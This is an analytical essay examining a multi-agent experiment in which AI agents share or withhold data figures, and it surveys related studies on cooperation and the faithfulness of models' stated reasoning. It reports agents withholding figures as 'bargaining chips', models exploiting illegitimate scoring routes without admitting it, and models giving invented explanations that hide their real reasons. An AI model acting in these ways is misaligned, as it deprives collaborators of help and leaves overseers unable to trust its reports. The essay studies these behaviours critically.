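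The prompt also grows during the game. It repeats the agent's messages, its past actions, posts on the public channel and the "private thoughts" the agent wrote in earlier rounds. An agent that writes down a plan to bargain sees it again in every later round, and its colleagues read its offers to trade. The ten agents in one run are therefore far from independent observations.

Agents are already trading routinely in the round 12 snapshot that Yadav and colleagues publish. Agent 3 promises on the public channel to "trade generously". Agent 10 advertises the Region 5 figure there, although agent 4 has already asked it for that figure twice. Agent 6 warns everyone about degraded information. Trading slows the team but doesn't stop it. The ten agents have completed 72 tasks and earned $720,000 between them, when perfect play would have completed roughly 120 tasks.

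Agent 4 is also partly to blame for its unfinished task. The directory lists agent 2 as another holder of the Region 5 figure, but agent 4 has never asked agent 2 for it.

The snapshot's directory gives every agent exactly ten figures, as if nobody had received anything in 12 rounds, and agent 4's own list lacks two figures that its notifications record as received. One of them is the last figure it needs for its second task. Agents are prompted to check their list before submitting, so an agent relying on this one would not submit a task it could complete. Yadav and colleagues may have simplified the example for print. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted nearly everything it could, which suggests that the real lists were usable. Yadav and colleagues promise to release their code, which would settle the question.

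### Results for the eight models

The table gives averages over five runs, with 95% confidence intervals for the number of tasks. Response rate is the number of truthful sends as a percentage of requests received, so unsolicited sends can push it above 100%. Submission rate is the share of completable tasks that the agents submitted.

| Model | Tasks finished | Share of ceiling | Response rate | Submission rate | Messages per task |
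|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 ± 2.9 | 78.9% | 108.1% | 99.8% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 ± 9.6 | 64.7% | 87.7% | 89.7% | 3.5 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 ± 17.3 | 50.4% | 94.6% | 95.4% | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 ± 8.7 | 45.8% | 52.0% | 89.6% | 10.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 ± 8.6 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 95.1% | 10.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 ± 7.3 | 30.5% | 65.9% | 67.9% | 5.0 |
| o3 | 34.4 ± 2.6 | 16.9% | 60.1% | 44.6% | 29.0 |
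| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 ± 1.6 | 5.8% | 77.0% | 11.0% | 24.0 |
| Perfect play | 204.0 ± 2.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.7 |

No model except perhaps Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the ceiling, and the others fell short for different reasons. GPT-5-mini submitted 95.1% of the tasks it could complete but sent fewer than half as many figures as its colleagues requested. GPT-4.1-mini answered requests more often than o3 did but submitted only about one in nine of the tasks it could complete.

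o3's record is the hardest to read. Its agents exchanged about 1,000 requests and figures per run, roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and finished about a fifth as many tasks. They also left more than half of their completable tasks unsubmitted. A rival would want that revenue, and so would an agent indifferent to everyone else, so at least this part of o3's failure looks like a competence error.

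o3-mini shows what the two rates leave out. It answered nearly every request and submitted nearly every task it could, yet finished only half of what was possible. A task has to go through asking, sending and submitting, and neither rate measures the asking. o3-mini's agents probably asked too late, or for too few of the figures they lacked.

The response rate alone is also a poor measure of withholding. An agent that asks three holders for the same figure needs only one of them to reply, so a rate of 33% could be harmless. The response rate was higher for o3 than for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, but each of those models finished more than twice as many tasks as o3. Yadav and colleagues therefore ran further versions of the game in which software took over either the asking or the sending.

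### Are more capable models less cooperative?

o3 finished a third as many tasks as o3-mini, a weaker model in the same family. Across all eight models, Yadav and colleagues found almost no relation between tasks finished and general capability. They measured capability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous replies. The correlation was 0.16 (p = 0.71), where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

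Eight models are too few to support much of a conclusion. The 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.16 runs from about −0.61 to 0.78, so more capable models could cooperate much less or much more. A sample this small would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about one time in four. The models also aren't independent draws, since four come from OpenAI and two from Google. And the outcome is the number of tasks finished, which depends on skill as well as willingness to share. The data do show that stronger models don't always do better or always do worse, since o3 did worse than a weaker model but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Flash by a wide margin.

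### Shorter, longer and larger games

Yadav and colleagues repeated the game with 10 rounds, with 30 rounds and with 20 agents. The number of tasks finished, as a share of what perfect play achieved in the same version, was:

| Model | 10 rounds | 20 rounds | 30 rounds | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77% | 79% | 83% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66% | 65% | 61% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 50% | 49% | 47% |
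| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 46% | 68% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66% | 39% | 39% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 30% | 25% | 27% |
| o3 | 15% | 17% | 25% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10% | 6% | 4% | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks first in every column and GPT-4.1-mini ranks last. o3 does badly in all four, so its low score is not specific to the 20-round game.

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini are much less steady. DeepSeek-R1 finished 76 tasks in the 10-round game, only 94 in the 20-round game, and 215 in the 30-round game. Both models had response rates of 100% over 10 rounds, but over 20 rounds the rates were 66.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.4% for GPT-5-mini. These rates come from the paper's appendix, which must count responses differently from the main results, because it gives o3-mini 70.5% where the main results give 94.6% for the same runs. Comparisons within the appendix should still be fair. A fixed tendency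 to withhold would have lowered the rates in the short game too. Cooperation may have broken down in some of the longer runs and held in others. The appendix suggests this, with an interval of ±31.4 tasks for DeepSeek-R1 over 20 rounds, but the main results give an interval of only ±8.7.

The figures reported for the 20-agent runs don't show whether agents in larger teams submitted less. Yadav and colleagues report that submission rates collapsed in the larger team, from 99.8% to 73.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 95.4% to 46.8% for o3-mini. But the larger-team figures are tasks completed as a share of the theoretical maximum, so they can't be compared with submission rates. Gemini's 73.2% is the 292.6 tasks it finished divided by the maximum of 400, and the figures for the other seven models work out the same way.

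The response rates for 20 agents have a different problem. Each is 0.85 times the same model's rate with ten agents, to within rounding, even for the perfect-play program. Nine separate measurements would be very unlikely to all shrink by the same factor. The rates look like the ten-agent rates multiplied by a constant, so it would be unwise to treat them as evidence that agents help less in a bigger team. The task counts don't have this pattern, and they fall modestly for most models and steeply for DeepSeek-R1.

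### Tests on models of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment on any model, but several studies from 2026 test something close to it.

The closest evidence comes from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, in which Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models a benchmark of 240 teamwork tasks. They scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone with all the facts, which rules out one explanation for failure, that the task itself was too hard. In the tests of sharing and seeking information, a scripted teammate has the deciding fact but doesn't realize it matters, and the model has to keep asking until the teammate reveals it. Five flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 88% of these tests on average, while seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, passed 30%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 94%, GPT-6 Astra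 91% and xAI's Grok 4.7 only 24%.

These models were asking for information, whereas agent 5 was supposed to give it. Another part of the benchmark is closer to giving, because the model can help a colleague who has not asked. Wu and colleagues tested six models on those tasks and found that the model had missed the need in 88 of 91 failures. When it noticed the need, it acted in 73 of 76 runs. The three closed models took the initiative in 92% of runs on a quiet working day and 72% on a busy one. The models resemble the children who overlooked a partner's dish when they had a treat of their own, and the results give little support to the idea that today's models see a need and decide to ignore it. The results don't rule that out for direct requests, which are much harder to miss.

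Wu and colleagues also found that general capability predicts much of a model's teamwork score. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.16, because that estimate has a wide interval, but it lowers the chance that more capable models generally cooperate less.

Other researchers have used "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts everyone starts with point to the wrong choice and the facts that would correct it are split among the group's members. Sharing them is free. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of four copies of Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. *CollabSim* (2026) reports 97% to 98% for GPT-5.5 on a similar task and 61% to 71% for Claude 4.6, depending on the agents' setup.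 A group can fail such a task because nobody mentions the decisive fact or because the others don't give it enough weight, so a low score is weak evidence of withholding.

Training can make models share more without reducing how often they fail by withholding. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewards models for useful disclosure in team tasks. Agents running Qwen3-8B, a small open model, disclosed 68.5% of their private information before training and 74.3% after. But the rate of failures that the researchers classed as withholding barely changed, from 18.5% to 18.7%.

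In Malenfant's game, an agent that helps gives up its own small reward, even when the look-up price is zero. At that price, Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the hazard every time and Anthropic's Fable 5 did so 55.6% of the time, although both agents would have earned more if both had looked.

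## Did automation and small payments show which models were unwilling?

Agent 4 may lack a figure because it never asked for it or because nobody sent it. To tell these cases apart, Yadav and colleagues had software take over one half of the exchange at a time. With automatic requests, the software sends every listed holder a request for each figure an agent's tasks lack, repeating this each round, and the agents decide whether to answer. With automatic answers, the agents make the requests, and the software truthfully supplies whatever they ask for. Agents submit their own tasks in both versions.

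When the software does all the asking, Yadav and colleagues treat how many tasks agents finish as a measure of cooperation, because they infer that agents who finish few must be withholding figures, delaying them or altering their values. When the software does all the answering, the same score measures competence, because failures must come from how agents ask or submit.

The table gives each score as a share of the score from perfect play. The last column is a rough check that is not in the paper. If the two versions measured separate abilities, multiplying their scores should give roughly the score in the ordinary game.

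| Model | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 73% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% | 22% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% | 14% |
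| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% | 4% |

o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show what the method can do. In the ordinary game they had similar response rates, 60.1% and 65.9%, and an observer might have guessed that they had the same problem. But o3 does very well once the software answers for it and no better than before when the software asks for it, so its teams were short of figures that colleagues had not sent. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the opposite pattern. Its agents supply nearly everything when the requests arrive automatically, but they ask for too little themselves.

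Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini and GPT-5-mini in the same class as o3. They write that the three models' low scores with automatic requests "cannot be explained by technical limitations". The last column of the table gives a reason to doubt this for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini. The product is within ten points of the ordinary score for six models, including o3, but far below it for those two.

### When automatic requests made things worse

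When software made the agents' requests for them, o3-mini's output fell by two thirds and GPT-5-mini's by half. Perfect automatic requests should never reduce a team's output if the agents stay as willing and able as before, so the automation must have changed something besides who made the requests.

| Model | Response rate, ordinary game | Response rate, automatic requests | Submission rate, ordinary game | Submission rate, automatic requests |
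|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94.6% | 76.5% | 95.4% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 45.4% | 65.0% | 95.1% | 70.5% |
| o3 | 60.1% | 61.7% | 44.6% | 42.6% |

GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests than before, yet its teams finished 38 tasks instead of 79. o3-mini answered a smaller share, but still more than three quarters. Both models also became worse at submitting tasks. As with o3's unsubmitted tasks, unwillingness to help colleagues does not explain this part of the decline.

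It may be a small part, though. The submission rate cannot be quite what its definition says, the share of completable tasks that agents submit. A team has 20 open tasks at any time, and a task leaves the list only when an agent submits it. o3's teams finished 34.4 tasks in the ordinary game, so no more than 54.4 can ever have been completable, and the agents must have submitted at least 63% of those. The reported rate is 44.6%. The numbers make sense if a completable task counts again in every round that it waits, in which case o3's agents were slow to submit and did not abandon more than half of their completable tasks. (Counting rejected submissions as failures would also fit, and would say less about delay.)

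On the first reading, 20 open tasks over 20 rounds make 400 task-rounds. With automatic requests, o3-mini's tasks were ready to submit in about 58 of these and GPT-5-mini's in about 54. In the rest, at least one figure was missing. Missing figures were the main bottleneck, as Yadav and colleagues say, but it is still unclear why the figures were missing.

### Too many requests?

The requests may have overwhelmed the agents. At the start of a game, 20 open tasks lack an average of 3.6 figures each, so the software sends about 72 requests in the first round, or seven to each agent. It resends unanswered requests each round, so an agent that answered nothing for ten rounds would have received about 70. Missing a few requests early on could therefore make later ones harder to handle, and agents trying to keep up might neglect their own tasks.

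Models get worse at following instructions as the number of instructions grows, and *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that separate studies have replicated this finding. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 16 models batches of very easy items, such as film reviews to sort into positive and negative, and asked for a total. To isolate the effect of quantity, they used only items that every model had got right one at a time. Success declined slightly with about 20 to 100 items and collapsed with larger batches, and the number of items mattered more than the length of the text. Enough short requests could therefore burden a model.

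But 70 requests are in the range where Chen and colleagues found only a slight decline. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average success rate of their 16 models, 37.7%, so it should have been one of the first to fail if the number of requests were enough to cause a collapse. Instead, its output nearly tripled in the sharing experiment when requests were automatic.

The published message counts are inconclusive. o3-mini's teams exchanged 23.3 messages per finished task with automatic requests and 4.4 without, or roughly 820 messages per run compared with 450. GPT-5-mini's total was a little over 800 in both versions. It is unclear whether these counts include the requests the software sent.

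A long history does not necessarily confuse a model if it is complete. In *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026) had an agent organise up to 20 meetings at once and then propose new times for one of them. An agent that could see every earlier reply did almost as well as one that received only the relevant conversation. When the software dropped the oldest replies, 97% of the proposals at the heaviest load repeated times that someone had already rejected, compared with about 11% when the agent saw everything. The model was GPT-5.6 Terra, from 2026, so the result is little evidence of how much o3-mini could read. But it suggests that an agent may fail to answer a request because the request is no longer in its context.

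In the sharing experiment's round 12 snapshot, agent 4's action log includes its requests for the Region 5 figure, but its message history doesn't. If the software trims old messages from these histories, agent 5 may not have been able to see some of the requests it seemed to ignore. The snapshot may also be an abridged example, since its other lists don't match each other either.

Teams can also fail to coordinate when there are few messages to read. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), teams of two agents that each held part of the input performed 15% to 49% worse than a single agent that held all of it. But in *AsymPuzl*, a puzzle in which two players each see part of the solution, GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 reliably shared everything they knew within two turns, while weaker models often ignored their partner's messages.

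Automating requests may also have removed a reason to help. In the ordinary game, agents often attach an offer to a request, as agent 5 did with its sales figure, but the software's requests presumably offer nothing in return. An agent used to trading might answer its colleagues' offers and ignore requests that come without one, which would count as evidence of unwillingness. This would explain why o3-mini answered a smaller share of requests than before, but not why GPT-5-mini answered a larger share.

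### How small gaps add up

A task is worth nothing until all four of its figures are in place, so a team can lose most of its output even if its members answer most requests. The following example is not from Yadav and colleagues. Suppose that:

- an agent needs all four figures from colleagues;
- each figure has a single holder;
- each holder sends its figure with probability *p*, independently of the others;
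- the agent asks only once.

The probability that the task becomes completable is then

P(completable) = *p*⁴

With *p* = 0.65, this is 0.65⁴, or 18%. The agents would have answered about two requests in three, but an observer who saw that fewer than one task in five could be completed might conclude that they were refusing to cooperate.

GPT-5-mini's response rate with automatic requests was 65.0%, and its teams reached 18.6% of the ceiling. This result matches the formula's prediction only by coincidence. The formula gives the share of tasks that become completable, but each task that can't be completed stays on the agent's list and blocks the next one. If agents asked only once, a team would finish about four tasks and then stall.

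The software repeated its requests every round. If each repeated request had a fresh 65% chance of success, all four figures would arrive after 2.5 rounds on average, and a team would finish about 115 tasks. GPT-5-mini's teams finished 38, which lies between the two extremes. A colleague who failed to send a figure in one round was therefore probably less likely than average to send it in the next. (This assumes that the response rate counts a repeated request only once, which is plausible because the game ignores duplicates.) Bad luck alone would not make failures persist in this way, but a policy of withholding, a stable misreading of the rules, or a habit of attending only to the newest messages would.

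The formula's prediction is far too low for the ordinary game. GPT-5-mini's response rate there was 45.4%, so the formula predicts that only 4% of tasks could be completed, yet its teams reached 38.6% of the ceiling. Agents can repeat a request or try another holder, and they already have some of the figures they need.

The formula's assumption that failures are independent is also doubtful. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with up to 12 simultaneous constraints. Given eight constraints, one model satisfied about 41% of them on average, and all eight in 5.7% of its replies. If its failures had been independent, it would have satisfied all eight in less than 0.1% of replies. The failures were therefore clustered, with some replies satisfying nearly every constraint. If sending works the same way, and an agent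 that sends one figure for a task tends to send the others, more tasks can be completed than the formula predicts.

The response rate is an imperfect estimate of *p*. With automatic answers, the software met every request, but the reported response rates were only 74.0% for GPT-5-mini and 73.4% for DeepSeek-R1. Agents may have asked colleagues who didn't hold the figure, or asked twice. If GPT-5-mini's way of asking limits its response rate to 74%, its 45.4% in the ordinary game means colleagues answered about 61% of the requests they could have answered. The same adjustment also gives 61% for o3, although its unadjusted rate was almost 15 points higher than GPT-5-mini's.

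### Nobody tested the ability to send

With automatic answers, o3 finished 193.6 tasks and its submission rate was 100%, so o3 knows how to submit a task and can follow the required format. But the automatic answers also made the game much simpler, because agents no longer had to handle each other's requests or bargain, and none of the figures were false. o3's slowness in the ordinary game could still be a competence error that appears only when there is more to deal with.

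The larger gap concerns sending, which even a willing agent must do carefully. Agents don't have to send anything when answers are automatic, and when only requests are automatic, any mistake in sending counts as a lack of cooperation. Neither version can therefore identify an agent that wants to send figures but does it badly, or one that withholds them because it thinks it would lose its own copy. Yadav and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that agents "choose not to (or fail to) send information".

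Understanding a message and acting on it are separate steps. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) calls the step from recovering a message's content to producing an action "action closure". It separates understanding from action by replaying the same message to the receiver. According to the paper, overall task scores do not distinguish useless messages from useful ones that the receiver fails to act on. Agent 5 could have read agent 4's request correctly and still not turned it into a send command.

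Automation showed that o3's failure was on the sender's side. It showed less about o3-mini, whose agents had answered 94.6% of requests before requests were automated. With that record, o3-mini was probably not unwilling to help in the ordinary game, whatever happened afterwards.

### A protocol, a bonus and hidden revenues

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to the ordinary game. In the first, they added a protocol headed "Optimal Policy" to the prompt, instructing agents to request everything they needed, send information to those who requested it, and submit tasks as soon as they could. In the second, they paid the sender $1,000, or 10% of a task's value, for each figure it truthfully sent. In the third, they hid the Revenue Board, public system messages and the agents' own earlier "private thoughts".

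The researchers expected the protocol to help models that lacked competence and the bonus to help unwilling ones. The table shows the number of tasks finished, with the change from the ordinary game in brackets.

| Model | Ordinary game | Protocol | Bonus | Hidden revenues and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 (+2%) | 162.8 (+1%) | 161.8 (+1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 (+6%) | 125.8 (−5%) | 112.2 (−15%) |
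| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 (+25%) | 123.0 (+20%) | 133.0 (+29%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 (+78%) | 137.3 (+47%) | 118.0 (+26%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.7 | 156.8 (+99%) | 137.3 (+75%) | 117.1 (+49%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 (+21%) | 68.2 (+10%) | 64.4 (+4%) |
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 (+83%) | 100.0 (+191%) | 42.0 (+22%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.8 | 19.4 (+64%) | 14.2 (+20%) | 25.2 (+114%) |

Of the three models classed as unwilling on the basis of automation, only o3 behaved as predicted. o3-mini gained less from the bonus than from either of the other changes. GPT-5-mini gained more from the protocol than from the bonus, and with the protocol it nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yadav and colleagues seem to have noticed the size of this gain but not the conflict, because they first attribute GPT-5-mini's failure to a lack of cooperation, then list it among the models "limited by competence"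 when they discuss the protocol.

The protocol also doesn't isolate competence, because one of its three lines is an order to send figures on request. The original prompt already contained something close to that order, but the protocol states it as part of the best policy, which makes it harder to suppose that bargaining would serve the group. A competent agent might obey the clearer order after holding out for a trade, or after being unsure what "cooperate" required. GPT-5-mini probably wasn't strongly determined to withhold, since a few lines of text with no reward attached doubled its output.

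### What the bonus changed

o3 finished almost three times as many tasks with the bonus, the largest proportional gain in the experiment. If the bonus had worked by overcoming a reluctance to send, the response rate should have risen sharply. It rose from 60.1% to 68.6%. The submission rate rose much further, from 44.6% to 77.4%, although the bonus paid nothing for submitting.

When a task needs several figures, small increases in sending can have large effects, but by the formula above, a rise from 60.1% to 68.6% would increase the number of completable tasks by a factor of only 1.7. Something else must explain the rest of the gain. o3's teams exchanged 29.0 messages per finished task in the ordinary game and 13.6 with the bonus, so perhaps they put less effort into bargaining, received figures sooner and had more attention left for their own tasks. With the protocol, output rose by 83%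 even though the response rate fell slightly, to 56.5%, and the teams again exchanged far fewer messages per task.

o3 still left some requests unanswered when each answer earned it $1,000. An agent that had withheld figures only because it had nothing to gain should have answered almost every request once it was offered that bonus. Under the logit rule, an agent that reliably acts on its preferences responds strongly to such a bonus, but o3 responded weakly. Some of its failure to answer probably came from error, or from a strategy that the bonus did not outweigh.

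Rivalry is one such strategy. Sending a figure that completes a colleague's task earns the sender $1,000 and the colleague $10,000, so an agent that cared about its place on the Revenue Board would still lose ground to the colleague. It is therefore hard to explain all of o3's improvement as the payment overcoming rivalry. But an agent that saw its figures as goods to sell may have accepted $1,000 as a fair price without comparing its earnings with anyone else's.

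An agent that reads that it will earn $1,000 for each figure it sends also learns that the game's designers consider sending useful, and it has a new reason to look for requests. If it had believed that sending a figure meant giving it up, the payment might reassure it or compensate it for the imagined loss. The bonus may even change the stated goal, because an agent could count the payments as part of the system's revenue. A new task lacks 3.6 figures on average, so supplying them would add about $3,600 to the task's $10,000. Yadav and colleagues had no version that praised sending without paying for it, so the effect of the money can't be separated from the effect of learning that sending is wanted.

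Some newer models share information without automation or small payments. Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, gave five copies of a model the same hidden mathematical functions to work out, and scored each agent only on its own predictions. The prompt mentioned a shared message board, but the agents weren't told to use it or that there were other agents. GPT-6 Astra's teams posted about 35 messages per run and Gemini 4 Argon's about 29. Argon's average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.943 with the board and 0.629 without it. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 posted nothing, but this was not gratuitous non-helpfulness, because nobody had asked them for anything or told them to share. In contrast to o3, the 2026 models that posted most needed no bonus to do it, even though posting earned an agent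 nothing directly.

### What hiding the revenues changed

Yadav and colleagues hid the Revenue Board to test whether seeing each other's revenues makes agents competitive. If o3 had been trying to beat the other agents, this should have helped it a good deal. Without the board, o3's teams finished 42.0 tasks instead of 34.4, with a 95% interval of ±12.6, so hiding it may have had no effect. Their response rate fell from 60.1% to 51.2%. Claude Sonnet 4's teams finished 15% fewer tasks without the board (112.2 ± 21.9, compared with 132.0 ± 9.6), but that drop is similarly uncertain.

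GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 improved more clearly, but the change hid who was ahead, shortened the prompt, and removed the notes in which agents had written their plans, all at the same time. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output, but it had struggled even when the software answered every request, so the shorter prompt explains its improvement at least as well as reduced competitiveness does. Without its notes, an agent that had decided in round 3 to hold out for a trade had to decide again each time, and it might have sent the figure for that reason alone.

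## Can the reasons that models give be trusted?

The notes that Yadav and colleagues hid from agents in that last version are also their most direct evidence about motive. The researchers searched 8,807 of these "private thoughts", from 45 runs, for language about withholding. They conclude that the models they had classed as unwilling failed because of "deliberate strategic choices" rather than a misunderstanding of the goal. The notes support this conclusion better for some of the three models than for others.

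### What the agents wrote

Yadav and colleagues searched the notes for four kinds of words and phrases: open withholding (forms of "withhold"), leverage ("leverage", "bargaining chip"), putting oneself first ("secure what I need first") and conditions ("await replies", "before sending"). A note counts as "hard defection" if it matches any of the first three. Matching only the conditional list is not enough, because an agent may have an innocent reason to wait for a reply. The researchers also counted market language, such as "trade" and "bargaining position".

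The last two columns of the results table compare the average number of tasks finished in the runs that included the notes and in the ordinary game.

| Model | Hard defection (share of notes) | Market terms per 1,000 words | Tasks per run, notes | Tasks per run, ordinary game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 39.3% | 27.1 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.1% | 14.1 | 113.6 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.7% | 5.2 | 156.4 | 93.5 |
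| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.3% | 1.4 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
| o3-mini | 0.1% | 3.2 | 27.2 | 102.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.1% | 1.0 | 43.8 | 62.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0% | 1.7 | 115.0 | 132.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.9 | 164.8 | 161.0 |

Most of the difference between o3 and the other models comes from leverage language, which appears 373 times in o3's notes, 159 times in GPT-5-mini's and once in o3-mini's. o3's rate of 39.3% has a reported margin of error of 8.2 points. With about 1,000 notes per model, the margin would be about 3 points if the notes were independent. It is probably larger because notes from the same run resemble each other.

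The result for o3-mini is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion. Yadav and colleagues put o3-mini in the same class as o3 because both did badly with automatic requests. But o3 wrote about leverage or withholding in two out of five notes, and o3-mini in about one in a thousand. Either the notes don't reliably show why models act as they do, or the two models behaved alike for different reasons.

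Several of the task counts differ too much from those in the ordinary game for the notes to have come from the same runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's count of 164.8 exactly matches its score in the version with the protocol, though this may be a coincidence. If the notes come from different versions of the game, comparisons between models are less reliable, because an agent whose prompt tells it to send figures on request has less reason to write about withholding them. However, the mismatch makes o3-mini's result more striking. Its teams finished only 27 tasks in these runs, even fewer than with automatic requests, yet its agents wrote almost nothing about holding figures back.

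### Matching words

A word search can misclassify what a model wrote because it ignores context. "No reason to withhold this" would count as hard defection, and so would "leverage agent 3's data to finish the forecast", where "leverage" just means "use". The search can also miss clear cases. o3's note about awaiting replies so that it could "retain" what it needed is the plainest statement of withholding that Yadav and colleagues print, but it matches only the conditional patterns among those they publish. Searching for market terms has a similar weakness. The researchers write that the game had no financial framing, but its prompt is full of budgets, sales data and revenues in dollars, so a model could use market terms just to describe the task.

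Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, shows how large such errors can be. Young examined 10,276 cases in which a model changed its answer to a multiple-choice question to match a hint planted in the question. Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint, first by searching for 38 word patterns and then by having Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the hint had served as a reason. When the hint was an expert's opinion, the patterns found an acknowledgement in 96.8% of cases and the judge in 53.9%. The models had often mentioned the expert without appearing to rely on the expert's opinion. Young claims only that the two methods measure different things, not that the judge was right.

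Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, found a similar problem when models played poker. A search for phrases such as "should raise" suggested that Claude Haiku 4.5 acted against its own stated decision 26.4% of the time. When the model had to state its decision on a labelled line, the rate was 0.7%. The search had often picked up moves the model had considered and rejected.

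The gap between 39.3% for o3 and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably too wide to come from word matching alone, so o3 almost certainly wrote more about bargaining. The exact rates are less reliable, because Yadav and colleagues report no check of the labels by human readers. Checking a few hundred notes would have been enough.

### When the agents wrote it

Yadav and colleagues describe the notes as reasoning that agents produce before they choose their actions. But the prompt's answer format puts the list of actions first and the private thoughts last. A language model writes from beginning to end, so unless the agents departed from the format, a note was an account of actions already written in the same reply and could not have influenced them. If o3 weighed whether to answer a request, it did so in its chain of thought, which the researchers did not have.

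The prompt also shapes what the notes contain. It requires an explanation of the agent's "complete strategy", which encourages strategic language, and its sample note describes helping a colleague "who asked earlier", which a model might copy. Both cooperative and scheming notes may therefore partly reflect the prompt.

Even a sincere, deliberate plan can rest on a misunderstanding, although Yadav and colleagues treat deliberate choice and misunderstanding as alternatives. When o3 called a figure with a value of 100 a "great bargaining chip", it may have taken that number for a price. The note counts as hard defection, but it is also some of the best evidence that o3 misread the rules.

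### Do stated reasons match causes?

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if the steps it writes correspond to the process that produced its answer (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). Many assume that models' reasoning is faithful. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also treated the written steps as a way to interpret the model.

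Nobody can directly observe how a model reaches an answer, so researchers usually test its stated reasons by planting a cause and checking whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks that had an illegitimate way to get a high score. The models learned to use it, but on most tasks they almost never wrote that they had.

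*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models and found acknowledgment rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double the earlier figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge more lenient. Models were least likely to acknowledge a hint about an answer they had supposedly given before (35.5%). Agents in the sharing experiment are in a loosely similar position when they read their plan from the previous round.

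Young also used keywords to compare how often the reasoning and the final answers mentioned the hint. On average, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned it, but only 28.6% of answers did. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and none of its answers. The private thoughts in the sharing experiment are part of the answer, so a motive could be missing from them but present in the chain of thought. The gap may be smaller there, though, because the agents were prompted to explain themselves, while the models in Young's study only had to choose among four options.

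A model asked to explain its answer may not give the true reason. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Nearly every list of scientists included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a reason for leaving him out into the model's own reasoning, as if the model had thought of it. Some of the inserted reasons were hateful and others mild, such as that pseudoscientists had misused his name. Across 50 such questions, the expected item then appeared in only 7% to 44% of lists, depending on the model and the type of reason. When the researchers asked why it was missing, the models gave the hateful reason in 1.0% to 17.9% of replies. They gave the mild reason more often, from 14.2% for the smallest model to 70.9% for the largest of the Qwen models.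 Otherwise they tended to invent a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields.

These rates are probably too low, because Hao and colleagues counted only replies that restated the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. They also appear to have asked the question even after lists that did include the expected item. The experiment still shows that reasoning can determine what a model does and yet be missing from the model's later explanation. The notes in the sharing experiment are also later explanations.

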